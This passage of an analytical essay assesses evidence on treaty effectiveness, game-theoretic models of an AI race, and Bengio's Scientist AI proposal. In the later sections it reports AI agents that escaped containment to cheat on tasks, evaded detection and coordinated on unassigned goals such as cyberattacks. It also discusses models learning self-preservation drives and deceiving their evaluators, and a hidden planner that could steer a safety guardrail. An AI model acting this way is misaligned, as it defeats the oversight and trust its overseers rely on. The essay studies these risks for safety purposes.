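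The test has a serious data problem. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that most of the emission figures were estimates used to fill gaps, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries reported to the United Nations. The method of filling the gaps may have produced the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) argued in their reply, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, that governments could respond only to the information available at the time, which was this dataset. That is a reasonable defence of the figures as a record of what governments believed about each other. But the test also requires data on what countries actually did, and the reported figures are better for that.

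Even with perfect data, the pattern would have more than one explanation. Rich countries used more CFCs, so a treaty that required every country to cut its use by the same percentage could produce much the same pattern, with the richest countries cutting the most tonnes.

The timing of the cuts is also ambiguous. Downs and colleagues say most of them came before ratification and treat this as a sign that the cuts were voluntary. But companies that expected the treaty's limits had reason to start early, as DuPont did when it resumed its research in 1986. Many large cuts also came later, such as those in the solvent CFC-113.

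Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion to Murdoch and Sandler. They compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation between countries, and found that the treaty had made a difference. Some atmospheric scientists have estimated a much larger effect. According to E&E News' *How the Montreal Protocol helped save the climate*, a 2007 study calculated that without the protocol, CFCs would have had a warming effect nearly half that of carbon dioxide emissions by 2010. But this estimate assumes that CFC use would have kept growing, so it includes cuts that the United States would have made alone in the treaty's effect. It is best read as an upper limit.

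### When the sulphur cuts began

Acid rain offers a better comparison, because some countries joined the 1985 sulphur protocol and others did not. But countries chose whether to join, and one whose emissions were already falling could sign without having to do much more. Simply comparing the two groups would then overstate the protocol's effect.

Most studies that tried to correct for this found no effect. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, studied 19 European countries from 1980 to 1994. Countries that ratified the protocol cut their emissions substantially, but the study found no significant effect from the protocol itself. Aakvik and Tjøtta (2007), in *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*, used data on 30 European countries from 1960 to 2002. They compared changes in emissions between countries that ratified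 the protocol and those that did not, allowing each country its own long-term trend, and also found no significant effect.

Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argues that the trends hid the effect. If a treaty makes emissions fall gradually, a curve fitted to the whole period will count much of the fall as something that would have happened anyway. Isaksen instead used synthetic control, as Dugoua did for CFC substitutes. This method compares each ratifying country with a combination of non-ratifying countries that resembles it in past emissions, income and fossil fuel use.

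Ten years after the starting date, sulphur dioxide emissions in the ratifying countries were on average 22% lower than in their twins. Canada was the only country whose emissions were not lower than its twin's. The average effect was statistically significant at the 1% level, but no single country's effect was significant at the 5% level.

This result depends heavily on the starting date, which Isaksen set at 1980, five years before the protocol existed. Almost the whole gap had opened by 1985. When Isaksen instead used 1987, the year the protocol took effect, the estimated effect was small and insignificant. Isaksen defends the earlier date on the grounds that a 1979 convention had already committed governments in general terms to reduce air pollution, with sulphur as the main concern. The protocol also measured cuts from 1980 levels, so governments that foresaw this had a reason to start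 cutting emissions immediately.

Isaksen acknowledges that countries with falling emissions may have been more willing to ratify, and this is hard to dismiss. The countries that appear most often in the twins are the United States, Iceland, New Zealand and Britain. All but New Zealand had joined the 1979 convention, so the convention alone cannot explain why the ratifying countries did better. The ratifying countries may have cut early because they expected a protocol, or they may have supported a protocol because they already planned to cut. Matching countries on their emissions before 1980 cannot separate these explanations, because a plan made in 1980 would not appear in earlier data. The result held when Isaksen changed the set of comparison countries, so it does not depend on the four that appear most often.

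Two later protocols are less open to this objection. For nitrogen oxides, Isaksen began the comparison in 1987, only a year before governments adopted the protocol, and emissions were 18% lower than in the twins after ten years. For volatile organic compounds, another ingredient of smog, the comparison began in 1990, also a year before the protocol, and the difference was 20%. But the European Community ordered large power plants to cut their emissions in 1988 and required catalytic converters in new cars from 1993. Isaksen suggests that these laws grew out of the wider cooperation. If Europe would have passed them anyway, the protocol on nitrogen oxides explains less of the 18% difference.

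### States that never wanted the bomb

Selection is an even bigger problem for the NPT. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes two kinds of member. One never wanted nuclear weapons and joined because it had nothing to give up. The other was planning to build them but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then made building them harder. The treaty changes only the second kind's behaviour. Researchers cannot easily tell the two apart, because a government that wants the bomb will try to look like one that doesn't.

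Of 13 earlier statistical studies, six linked the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with less proliferation, while seven found mixed results or no significant link. To improve on these studies, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated in 2016 how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then paired members with non-members that looked very similar on this and other measures. In the matched sample, the chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

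CSIS considers this the most credible statistical estimate so far, but not proof of a causal effect. If members were less interested in nuclear weapons in ways the data did not capture, the comparison would exaggerate the treaty's effect. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, so a few changes in the data can alter the results.

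The estimate also does not separate the treaty's effect from the effect of the pressure that came with it. A study of membership alone would attribute South Korea's restraint to the treaty, although American threats helped produce it. The treaty and the threats may have worked together, since by joining, South Korea had made a promise that the United States could enforce.

### A review of 224 studies

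A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues combined the results of 224 quantitative studies of treaties in six policy areas: the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. Only trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman, who both co-wrote the review, summarise it in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

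In the other five areas, the reviewers compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, and procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement was associated with better results. The reviewers' published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that they planned the comparisons by policy area and enforcement before seeing the data.

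The review is still weak evidence about any particular treaty. An average for environmental treaties can conceal a success like Montreal among many failures. Poirier and Hoffman also say that some treaties may lack good studies. If Isaksen is right, several of the studies that found no effect began measuring too late or used trends that hid the effect. Combining studies does not remove an error that many of them share.

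This is more plausible because the review also found that treaties appeared to have larger effects when researchers measured from signing rather than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves change what governments regard as normal. Governments and firms may also be preparing for rules they know are coming.

Selection may also explain the link between enforcement and success. Governments that already intend to keep a promise may be more willing to accept penalties because they have less to fear from them. If so, the most successful treaties have penalties because their members were already committed, and adding penalties to a weak treaty might only drive members away.

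### How the five explanations fare

If states comply because treaties require only what their governments already wanted to do, the view that costs and exposure to harm determine states' behavior gains the most support. Murdoch and Sandler's results, if their data are sound, show that rich countries cut CFCs roughly as their own interests would suggest. But Fuhrmann and Lupu found that similar countries behaved differently depending on whether they had joined the NPT. If that difference is real, national interests do not fully explain what states do.

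The review supports the view that a treaty must enforce itself, partly because it found that treaties negotiated among more countries tended to have smaller effects. Rules on oil pollution from tankers show how enforcement can work. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but ships discharged several times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. The pollution protocols that Isaksen studied, however, had no comparable penalties. If they did cut emissions by about a fifth, Barrett's model of free riding is too pessimistic.

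Downs and colleagues give the producers' view some unexpected support by conceding that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution combined. Their test of depth may also understate what a treaty achieves over time. By 1992 a faster phase-out of CFCs was easier for many firms because substitutes were close to market, so it may have looked shallow. But Dugoua found that work on those substitutes had more than doubled after 1987, and the treaty probably contributed to the increase.

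None of these studies isolates the effect of a leading power. Trade treaties have the best record, and American pressure helped to enforce them. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States retaliated, or publicly threatened to, in half of the disputes it took to GATT, sometimes without waiting for GATT's approval. The success of trade treaties therefore fits both the hegemonic view and the view that enforcement matters. The NPT's apparent effect also fits both views.

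The evidence on inspection is mixed. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has built nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its inspections. The review found no benefit from transparency, but it grouped security treaties with human rights and environmental ones, so it is not a test of arms inspection. The 1922 naval treaty, which relied on warships being easy to see, suggests that seeing a violation may not be enough. Two American aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced. According to a historian cited by Downs and colleagues, the United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding effectively to the ones it knew about or suspected.

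## Whether a shared catastrophe gives rivals reason to stop

The more a treaty demands, the more a member can usually gain by breaking it. This would not hold if a breach brought disaster on the state that committed it. Many people who want limits on frontier AI fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in almost every economically relevant domain, could escape its makers' control and bring disaster on every country, including the one that built it. If rival governments shared this fear, each might hold back for its own sake. Economists had already worked out a similar argument for climate change, where the feared disaster is a sudden shift such as the loss of the polar ice sheets.

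### Known and unknown thresholds

Barrett's earlier models assumed that every extra cut in pollution brings a little more benefit. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) added a threshold, and each country suffers a large extra loss if countries' combined cuts fall short of it.

In one example, 20 countries must together cut 600 units, or 30 each, to avoid a catastrophe. Each unit cut gives every country a benefit of 1, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2, so cutting 30 costs it 450. Without the threat of catastrophe, each country would cut only 1 unit. Suppose 19 countries cut their 30 units and the last one cuts only 1. It saves 449.5 in costs and gives up 29 in benefits, so it comes out 420.5 ahead before counting the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost it more than 420.5, it does better by cutting its full share.

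The countries are then in an assurance game, because none of them can prevent the catastrophe alone. A treaty only has to coordinate them on the better outcome. Barrett writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions had a similar effect, but negotiators had to design them.

A smaller catastrophe is harder to avoid. If each country would lose between 50 and 420.5, the countries as a group should still prevent it, but each would gain by leaving the work to the others. With these numbers, no treaty in the model succeeds.

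Uncertainty about where the threshold lies matters much more than uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be, since countries can act on the average loss. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 700 units, and the catastrophe would cost each country 1,000. If countries knew the threshold, that loss would be enough to make each of them do its share. When they don't know it, cutting one more unit lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1 in 200. That is worth 5 to the country that makes the cut, or 6 with the ordinary benefit of 1, while its thirtieth unit costs about 30. Each country therefore does less, and the total falls far below 500. The same unit would bring the 20 countries a combined gain of 120, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

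### Experiments with a threshold

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this prediction on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten for real money. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip bought paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer chips than a set threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and made non-binding pledges of how many chips they would each buy.

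When the threshold is exactly 150 chips, each student's share is 15, which cost €6. A student who buys none while the others buy their shares saves €6 but loses €15.75. When the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, buying one more of the more expensive chips lowers the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point. The chip costs €1 and is worth up to €2 to the whole group, but it is worth at most 20 cents to the buyer, 15 cents from the lower risk and 5 cents paid back.

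There were ten groups in each version of the game:

| Threshold | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

When the threshold and loss were known, only two groups failed, each because one member bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, students commonly broke their pledges. They proposed higher targets than in the other games, about 166 chips on average, and then bought about half as many. In the follow-up questionnaire, they said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

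Better science might narrow the uncertainty, so Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how narrow it must be. In theory, with the same prices, an extra chip lowers the risk enough to be worth its price to the buyer only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15.8 chips.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who bought at least what they had pledged |
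|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The figures in the first and last rows match those of 2012, so they probably come from the same groups, and the new evidence is in the middle three rows. That evidence supports the theory well. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not help any group avoid catastrophe, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 made a large difference.

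Unlike rival states, these students all knew the same odds, played only once, and had nothing to gain from one another's losses. They could also talk beforehand, which seems to help. In an earlier experiment that Barrett discusses, players knew the threshold but could not communicate, and half the groups failed.

### A race between two states

Pollution builds up from what many countries do, but a single state might build a dangerous superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model this as a contest between two states. Each either races or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. One of them eventually builds superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1, and the other quantities are:

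- C, the cost of losing control of superintelligence, which both states suffer
- W, the winner's advantage, which leaves the loser of a safe race with 1 − W
- s, the chance that a state that raced and won keeps control (a state that paused always keeps control)
- σ, the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence

The leading state is also more capable, which gives it a better chance of winning. Racing improves a state's chance against a rival that pauses, but by less when σ is high.

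Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, a 15% risk of disaster. They base this on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on this scale. If W is 1, so that the loser gets nothing, a state's payoff is:

(chance of winning) × (its own chance of keeping control if it wins) − C × (chance that the winner loses control)

Take two equal rivals, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause or both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races alone raises its chance to about 82%. The payoffs for three values of C are:

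| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

The formulas divide the values of C at 1.59 and 8.86. Below 1.59, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, which Roussel and colleagues call "Preemption". When C is 1, for example, both race although both would prefer a joint pause. Between 1.59 and 8.86, each does best by copying its rival ("Trust"). Above 8.86, each does better by pausing whatever its rival does ("Safe Harmony").

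The fourth outcome, "Subversion", requires unequal rivals. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. Under the formulas, the leader then pauses and the laggard races when C is between 0.97 and 3.66. The leader expects to win anyway, so it has little reason to take a risk. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33% by racing while the leader pauses.

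A smaller prize makes restraint easier. With W at 0.7, the lines for equal rivals fall to 0.81 and 5.91. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the common assumption that the winner would take everything. If they are right, W is well below 1. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the lines more, to 0.76 and 2.16, because racing then does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

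In an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, C could not exceed the value of winning. Letting C exceed that value is reasonable if losing control could mean human extinction, and it accounts for much of the more hopeful result.

### If a pause means that nobody wins

The model makes pausing unusually attractive, because if two equal states both pause, each still has a 50% chance of a completely safe victory. The model therefore fits a slower, more careful race better than a moratorium, during which nobody would win. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, called for such a moratorium, which would ban developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it.

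A stricter version of the model, which Roussel and colleagues do not consider, can allow for this. Suppose that both states get 0 if both pause, and that a state racing alone is certain to build superintelligence. Racing alone is then worth s − (1 − s)C, and a state will refrain only if this is no more than 0:

C ≥ s/(1 − s) = 0.85/0.15 = 5.67

Losing control must therefore be at least 5.67 times as bad as a safe victory is good, compared with 1.59 times in the original model.

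The range in which a state pauses regardless of its rival also disappears. If the rival races, it will certainly build superintelligence, and the danger is 15% whether one state races or both do. A state that joins the race at least gains a chance of winning. So even when C is enormous, each state pauses only if it is confident enough that the other will too.

How confident a state must be that its rival will pause depends on C. With W still at 1, the state should pause if it puts that chance at 89% or higher when C is 6, 55% when C is 8, and 17% when C is 20. A government that regards loss of control as far worse than any victory could justify can therefore accept quite weak assurances, while one whose C is only just above the threshold needs near certainty.

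*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model, in which nothing happens if neither side builds. It states how likely catastrophe must be for mutual restraint to be stable. A 10% risk is enough if catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% risk is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The post assumes that losing the race is as bad as winning it is good, but this does not affect the thresholds, because they depend only on how racing alone compares with a joint pause.

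*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements that AI chips would help enforce, and notes that a state that breaks an agreement may not win. Under assumptions the paper treats as reasonable, breaking the agreement is rational only for a state that is at least about 75% sure of winning. Quick detection would help keep a state's confidence below that level.

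### Races that take time

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American think tank RAND, study a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of still coming first, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when:

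(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2. Both countries accelerate if the shared loss is below 2, and they are in an assurance game if it is above 2.

In RAND's model, as in Roussel and colleagues', someone always wins the prize, so restraint means going more slowly rather than stopping. But in RAND's model, one accelerating country is enough to impose the full harm, c, on both, even if the careful country wins. A country therefore gains no safety by holding back alone, and it will accelerate whenever it expects its rival to, however large c is.

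Abraham and colleagues also model a race over many rounds, in which AGI arrives at an unknown time and countries earn money from less advanced AI until then. If c is 1 in the example above, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Over many rounds, with a 10% chance of reaching AGI in each, both countries can keep to the normal pace as long as it earns each of them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 1 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder as governments come to believe that AGI is near. It is unclear why the normal pace would earn more in the meantime, since faster development usually gives a company better products to sell.

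In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any moment, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

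Instead of stopping, the firms can keep exactly level with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. If both pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If disaster would arrive at a lower rate than this, the firms cannot keep pacing because each would gain by racing. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up more, (1 − g)α. If the rate of disaster is above this second value, a permanent race is not stable because a leading firm would slow down for a while even against a rival that never does. Between the two values, both racing and pacing are stable.

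With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves faster, at g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms give up less growth to keep pace with it. Governments can therefore encourage restraint by funding safety research, without changing anyone's opinion of the danger.

Secrecy, by contrast, makes pacing harder to sustain. If each firm sees its rival's models only after a delay, when the rival releases them, a firm can build up a lead before the other reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough. Both firms in the model also know exactly how far safety research has progressed and when they would overtake it. Only the students in the successful groups had this kind of knowledge.

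### Fear of the rival

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion without a detailed model. They accept the usual assumption of those who favour racing, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that it makes the race self-defeating. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the data centres first. A system able to defeat a great power would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge might gain too much power for democracy to survive. Both states should therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, which puts them in an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma.

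Katzke and Futerman argue that inspection could be "far from perfect" and still work, because joint restraint is so much better than a race. But one of their examples suggests a more demanding standard. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would be as bad for the United States as losing control. A government that cares only about the state's survival will therefore build. To change its mind, an agreement would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese project to below 10%. The dangers of war and of concentrated power would make racing less attractive and relax this requirement, but they do not estimate by how much.

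Those who think racing remains rational often fear that a rival will reach superintelligence first. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be extremely unstable in a close race because a country could too easily break out of it and reach superintelligence first. The commentator Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can keep to deter an attack without using them. If a rival secretly builds a superintelligence that it can control, Ash argues, it is too late to retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

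That figure follows only if catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. Most people would consider extinction much worse than that, but some leaders might disagree. A reader of the post replied that a leader who expected superintelligence to bring a vastly longer life might value winning almost as much as avoiding extinction. The rest of Ash's argument, which is about trust, explains why a state might race if it suspected its rival of cheating, but not why it would race if it knew the rival had stopped.

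Aschenbrenner also argues, and this is harder to answer, that governments that take superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see how much power it could bring. In these models, C measures how bad a disaster would be relative to the value of winning, so C may not rise if both seem larger. Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising. They point out that since 2023 researchers have signed public warnings, opinion polls have shown concern, and governments have set up AI safety institutes. These are evidence of greater fear, but they don't show whether the value governments place on winning has grown more slowly.

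Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, agrees that the gains from cheating would make any treaty unstable, and suggests that governments and companies publicly agree that nobody should profit from breaking one. A well-behaved superintelligence would learn of this agreement and refuse to reward the cheats who built it. But a state prepared to cheat would also try to build a system that obeyed the state. Manheim replies that a system indifferent to broken promises would endanger its own makers. A government that accepted this would have another reason not to cheat, but it would probably already be worried about losing control.

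### When governments disagree about the danger

In the experiments with poker chips, students who did not know whether they would lose €10 or €20 did at least as well as those who knew the amount. Governments may therefore not need to know whether a loss of control would kill everyone or merely cripple the world economy, provided the average outcome is bad enough.

But the students all faced the same uncertainty, while governments may hold different beliefs about the risk. Roussel and colleagues leave that case for later work. In the stricter version of their model, if two governments both think losing control would be 20 times as bad as winning is good, they can still disagree about whether to race. One puts the risk at 15% and would pause if it trusted its rival. The other puts it at 1%, so racing alone is worth 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79 to it, and it races. The first government knows this, so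 it races too. Agreement therefore depends on the less worried government, and further warnings to the more worried one don't change the outcome.

Governments may also misjudge each other's beliefs. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that states probably agreed more firmly about the danger of nuclear war than they do about AI. It still assumes that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably share a conviction that it is dangerous. The students' pledges are a reason to doubt that assumption. When the threshold was uncertain, they asked for more from the group than students in the other games did, and then contributed less. A government that intended to race would also have a motive to express concern, since it would gain if its rival paused.

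The greatest difficulty may be that nobody knows at what level of capability the danger begins. Suppose that each step in AI gives a state an advantage worth 1 at its rival's expense, and that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 15 for each. If both know that the next step is fatal, a state that takes it alone ends up with −14, while joint restraint gives it 0, so neither will take the step if it trusts the other. Now suppose that the fatal step is equally likely to be any of the next hundred. The expected loss from one step is only 0.15, so a state that takes it alone gains 0.85 on average. If both take it, their advantages cancel out and each is left with −0.15. Each does better by going ahead whatever the other does, and the same reasoning applies to the step after that.

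This helps explain why some models of the AI race are more hopeful than the experiments. Roussel and colleagues treat the whole race as one decision with a 15% risk, which is large enough to deter a worried state. Divided among a hundred decisions, the same total risk might deter nobody. If one enormous training project could take AI most of the way to superintelligence, governments would face something like the single decision in the model, and restraint would be easier. If companies instead release slightly better systems every few months, governments are closer to the position of the students who did not know the threshold.

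Accidents and tests of AI systems could show more precisely where the danger begins. In the example above, restraint becomes stable only when fewer than 15 steps could still be the fatal one. Both governments would also have to believe the evidence before either took that step.

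## Whether frontier AI has a safe substitute

Governments that cannot agree on where the danger from AI begins might still accept limits if they would give up little. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists available alternative technologies among the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol work. Critics of the comparison doubt that AI has such an alternative. In a discussion that Tom Dlal started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called the ozone problem exceptionally easy because a few plants made nearly all the chemicals, which were simple to replace.

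The pessimistic argument has three premises:

1. Limits on CFCs held because a replacement gave users the same service at a small added cost.
2. Buyers of frontier AI want capability itself.
3. The danger of frontier AI comes from its capability.

If all three are true, anything that removes the danger also removes what buyers pay for. No company could then sell a safe replacement, and a treaty could only make everyone go without.

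### How good the CFC replacements had to be

The premise about CFCs is roughly true of refrigerators. DuPont expected the new coolants to cost up to ten times as much as the old ones. But if a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of the old coolant, a tenfold increase adds only $18, or less than 4%, to its price. Some buyers of AI could also absorb a large price rise. If a model does for $5 what an employee would do for $500, then even at $50 it would cost a tenth as much as the employee.

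The Montreal Protocol restricted some chemicals before they had good substitutes. When countries signed it in 1987, industry could not yet make most of the replacements affordably, and industrial countries later stopped making halons although the alternatives were imperfect. A treaty on AI therefore need not wait for a finished substitute. But chemists in 1987 already knew which molecules to work on, so it matters whether AI researchers have a comparable candidate for a safe substitute.

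Some arms treaties succeeded without any substitute in this sense. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles and gave neither army a new weapon to do the same job. In return, each side got the removal of the other's missiles. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed AI treaty, cites both arms treaties and the CFC ban as precedents, but warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be routine.

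### Whether capability is the source of the danger

The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that an AI system is dangerous only if it has both the capability and the intention to do harm. Since capability will probably keep growing, he wants to separate a system's understanding of the world from any goals it might have. *The Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the Montreal non-profit Bengio founded in 2025, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It proposes increasing intelligence while limiting the other two.

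Recent incidents give this view some support. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated on goals that nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks. An agent is a system that plans and acts on its own to reach a goal. The problem in these cases was what the agents were trying to do, which shows that goals matter. But the incidents don't show that capability is harmless, because the agents also needed considerable skill, and weaker agents with the same aims would have done less harm.

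### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) traces unwanted goals to the way companies train AI. A model first learns to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for results, which can teach it to deceive the people who judge those results. The paper proposes an alternative, "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) sets out the design in detail.

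Engineers would first convert most of the training texts into records of who said what. If a company announces that its new drug works, the record contains only the fact that the company said so on a certain date. The system would have to estimate separately how likely it is that the drug works. It might attribute the announcement to the drug's success, the company's wish to sell it, or both. The system would therefore learn about people's goals as facts about the world and be less likely to copy them.

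The main component, the Predictor, learns to estimate each statement's Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from combining initial assumptions with all the evidence in the data. A second component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and the Predictor estimates how likely each one is.

The most important rule is that no part of the Predictor's training may depend on what happens after it gives an answer. Engineers could not reward it for pleasing users, or even choose one version over another because it had led to better results in practice. When the system is in use, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an answer or action is to cause harm, and blocks it if the risk is too high. The same guardrail could check other companies' agents, for example before an agent installs a software patch.

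The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would be too likely to cause serious harm even behind the guardrail:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all the Predictors that could result from random starting values are grouped by how closely they match the training target. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

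Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because a major disaster would require many false assurances of safety that all fit together. If it took ten, and a randomly chosen Predictor had an independent 10% chance of giving each one, only one Predictor in ten billion would give all ten. The errors of a Predictor with a hidden goal would not be independent, because they would all serve that goal. Bengio and colleagues argue that no part of the training rewards such a pattern, so it could arise only by accident.

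The argument is weakest here. The theorem holds for any C, but it is reassuring only if C is small, and nobody has measured C in a real system. To predict scheming people, a Predictor must represent how they scheme, and training might strengthen the parts of the network that do this. The paper acknowledges that a hidden planner could in principle give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety, but argues that this too would be very rare. It also states what converting the texts must achieve, but doesn't provide a finished method for doing it.

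### What Scientist AI would give up

A Predictor could help a researcher judge hypotheses or choose experiments, but it would not write and test a program on its own. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* stresses that the Predictor is not an assistant, and compares it to a network of theories that people can query. Bengio conceded to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in April 2026 that this is a commercial problem, because the world is demanding and building agents.

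Bengio proposes turning the Predictor into an agent by asking it which action is most likely to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule. He expects similar guarantees to hold for such an agent, but the 2026 paper does not cover agents built on the Predictor. Although the agent would provide the service most buyers want, only the Predictor on its own currently has a published safety argument.

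The argument also leaves out misuse. A government with a superhuman Predictor could use it to plan a war or suppress its opponents, and Bengio now thinks that a few people seizing power with AI is a more likely catastrophe than an accidental loss of control. So Scientist AI might remove a government's fear of losing control of its own system, but the government would still fear a rival's. HFCs were also a partial remedy, since they spared the ozone layer but warmed the climate.

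Progress so far has been mostly theoretical. Wiblin reports that LawZero has raised about $35 million, while training a model of frontier size would cost billions. Be Giant's favourable November 2026 article, *How to keep AI in check?*, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with a guardrail. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This claim follows from the theory, and LawZero's proposed experiments would test the theory's assumptions. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that would still need independent verification and operational controls.

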